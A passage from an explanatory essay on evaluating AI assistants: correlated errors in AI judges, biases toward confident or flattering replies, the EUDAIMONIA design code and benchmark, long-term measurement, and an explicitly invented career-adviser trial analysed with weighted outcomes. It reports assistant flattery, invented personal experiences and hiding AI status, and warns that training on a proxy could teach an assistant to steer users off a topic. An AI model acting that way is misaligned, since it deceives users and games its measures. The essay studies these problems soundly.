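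More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges. The models picked the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges and made its majority vote slightly more accurate.

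### A shared taste for confident prose

User ratings, surveys and AI judges may share a bias towards confident writing. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive replies and that assertiveness distorted their judgements of errors. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. Voters tended to favour confident statements and mark down replies that admitted uncertainty. They also favoured factually correct replies, so the votes still carried useful information.

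*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models, which learn from such comparisons, scored the same reply higher when it came with a higher stated confidence, even if the reply was the worse of the pair. An accountant won over by a confident tone may also say in a survey that the advice was excellent, and the company would then have three high scores that all resulted from that tone.

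AI judges also make mistakes that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of replies that differed mainly in flattery. AI judges preferred the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Human ratings could therefore help correct this error, though not a bias that people and AI judges share.

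To find out how much two measures' errors overlap, evaluators need some cases where they know the right answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples. Experiments that assign the user's goal, such as the Minecraft study, could provide them.

### Measures that do not depend on the user's opinion

A test without the assistant measures what the user has learned. The assistant's confident prose can't raise a student's mark in an exam where AI is not allowed. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar check, in which a test is a poor measure of ability if coaching improves test results but not schoolwork. In the Turkish maths trial, GPT Base raised practice grades but lowered exam grades, so it failed this check. Users of a career adviser could compare two job offers without it, and an expert could mark how well they noticed the differences in pensions, hours and risk.

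Payroll records can show whether people found work, and bank records can show whether they missed a mortgage payment. These outcomes are noisy because they depend on the local economy and luck, but their errors probably have little in common with the errors in ratings. The outcomes may still be the wrong thing to measure, as pay would be for the accountant.

Evaluators can also check an assistant's behaviour against a written standard. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a Social AI Design Code with three principles: chatbots should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations beyond what users need. They consulted more than 30 psychologists and safety staff at AI companies and drew on research into how flattery and personal disclosures create attachment.

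In May 2026, Huang and colleagues released the 969 opening messages in their benchmark, also called EUDAIMONIA. Some come from real ChatGPT users, and others are rewritten from real messages. An AI judge checks each model's replies for violations such as unprompted praise, invented personal experiences or failing to tell a confused user that the assistant is an AI. Of 26 models, Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of 3,147 checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers selected messages likely to cause violations, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

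AI judges from two other companies ranked the models almost identically. AI judges often share errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but Huang and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with those of human annotators. The researchers describe the violations as possible causes of harm and do not claim to have measured harm. Randomised trials would be needed to show whether assistants that follow the code leave their users better off.

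### The objection of paternalism

Some adults want praise, warmth or a companion that talks as if it had feelings. If they choose such an assistant and say they are happy with it, an evaluator who marks it down may be replacing their values with those of psychologists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares the values in their code, but reply that each requirement is a default that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play.

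This reply is stronger for some requirements than for others. Telling people they are talking to a machine helps them judge for themselves. Withholding praise they enjoy is harder to defend without evidence that the praise harms them or that they would reject it on reflection.

Relying on ratings isn't neutral either. A company that trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings favors users' opinions right after they read a reply over their opinions a year later, when they may regret having followed it. One compromise is to report violations of the code separately from ratings and outcomes, so that people who reject a requirement can ignore violations of it.

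### Following users for longer

Most of these measures would be more useful if researchers collected them over months or years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026), a position paper from a team led by Google researchers, calls for this and gives the example of someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In a single conversation, this may just be curiosity about the topic, but once a week for ten weeks it may be a sign of a serious problem. An evaluation that examines each conversation separately would miss the difference.

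Mitchell and colleagues propose developing measures of how users change, datasets that follow people over long periods, and training methods that use both to reduce harm. Trials can identify causes, but they usually last only weeks and lose participants. Records of ordinary use cover more people but can't show what caused a change, and simulated users become unrealistic over long periods. They therefore suggest combining all three sources of evidence.

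Much of this has yet to be built. Companies own most of the long-term records, and sharing them could expose what users said in confidence. Psychologists have tested questionnaires for loneliness and well-being, but AI tools that estimate such things from a person's messages need further validation, since someone may be depressed without ever mentioning it.

Training on these measures is also risky. If a developer rewards an assistant for reducing signs of depression in users' messages, the assistant may learn to steer people away from talking about depression. The developer would need to keep at least one measure, such as a separate questionnaire, out of training.

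### The career adviser after a year

Suppose the company randomly assigns 20,000 users equally to versions A and B of its career adviser, and all of them answer a survey a year later. Before the trial, it decides to report separate results for the fifth of users who have no savings. These are the invented results:

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, the same in both groups | 62% | 71% |
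| Average session | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Regret their career decision | 15% | 20% |
| – users with savings | 14% | 17% |
| – users without savings | 19% | 32% |
| In work | 90% | 90% |
| – users with savings | 91% | 92% |
| – users without savings | 86% | 82% |

The company can leave session length out of the comparison, because a longer session may be either a benefit or a cost. It can then give each of the other measures a weight. Let a user being in work count as 1, a thumbs-up as $r$ and a regretted decision as $-q$. B's advantage over A per 100 users is

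$$\begin{aligned}
\text{with savings:} &\quad 9r + 1 - 3q \\
\text{without savings:} &\quad 9r - 4 - 13q \\
\text{all users:} &\quad 9r - 5q
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose everyone involved agrees that a thumbs-up is worth at most a tenth as much as having a job, and that a regretted decision is no worse than not having one. Then $r$ lies between 0 and 0.1, and $q$ lies between 0 and 1.

Even with the weights that favour B most, $r = 0.1$ and $q = 0$, B is worse by 3.1 for users without savings. Chance is unlikely to change this, since B would still be behind by 0.8 if employment fell by only 1.7 percentage points, the lower end of the 95% interval (1.7 to 6.3). Someone who cared only about what users want on the day they ask could still prefer B, but would have to reject the agreed limits.

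For users with savings, B's advantage ranges from −2 to 1.9, depending mostly on how heavily regret is weighted. For all users together, B is better only if a regretted decision counts for less than 1.8 thumbs-up. Averaging across users is a value judgement, because it lets a small gain in employment for the larger group offset a bigger loss for people without savings.

| Conclusion | When it holds |
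|---|---|
| B is worse than A for users without savings | At every agreed weighting |
| Giving B only to users with savings is better than giving it to everyone | At every agreed weighting |
| B is better than A for users with savings | Only if regret counts for little |
| B is better than A on average | Only if a regretted decision counts for less than 1.8 thumbs-up |
| Either version is better than no assistant | The trial cannot show this |

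The company should therefore not give B to users without savings, if it can identify them, for instance by asking. It still has to choose a version for everyone else. How much their extra regret should count depends partly on what caused it. B may have led them into worse decisions, or it may have encouraged more of them to try something new and discover its drawbacks.

Suppose $r$ is 0.05, and the company thinks the two explanations are equally likely. It sets $q$ at 0.8 if the decisions were worse and 0.2 if users were only more adventurous. B's advantage per 100 users with savings is then either −0.95 or 0.85. The average is −0.05, so the company would choose A. If it could first learn which explanation was right, it would choose B half the time and gain 0.85 in those cases, or about 0.43 on average. We can calculate the value of perfect information about the other measures in the same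 way, using the uncertainty in the trial's results.

| What the company could learn | Average gain per 100 users with savings |
|---|---|
| The exact difference in thumbs-up | Less than 0.01 |
| The exact difference in employment | 0.15 |
| Whether the extra regret reflects worse decisions | 0.43 |

More ratings would be almost worthless here. The best next step is to ask users of both versions how satisfied they are with their lives, and ask again a year or two later. But if the company is still deciding whether to offer a career adviser at all, it first needs a comparison group of people who don't have one.
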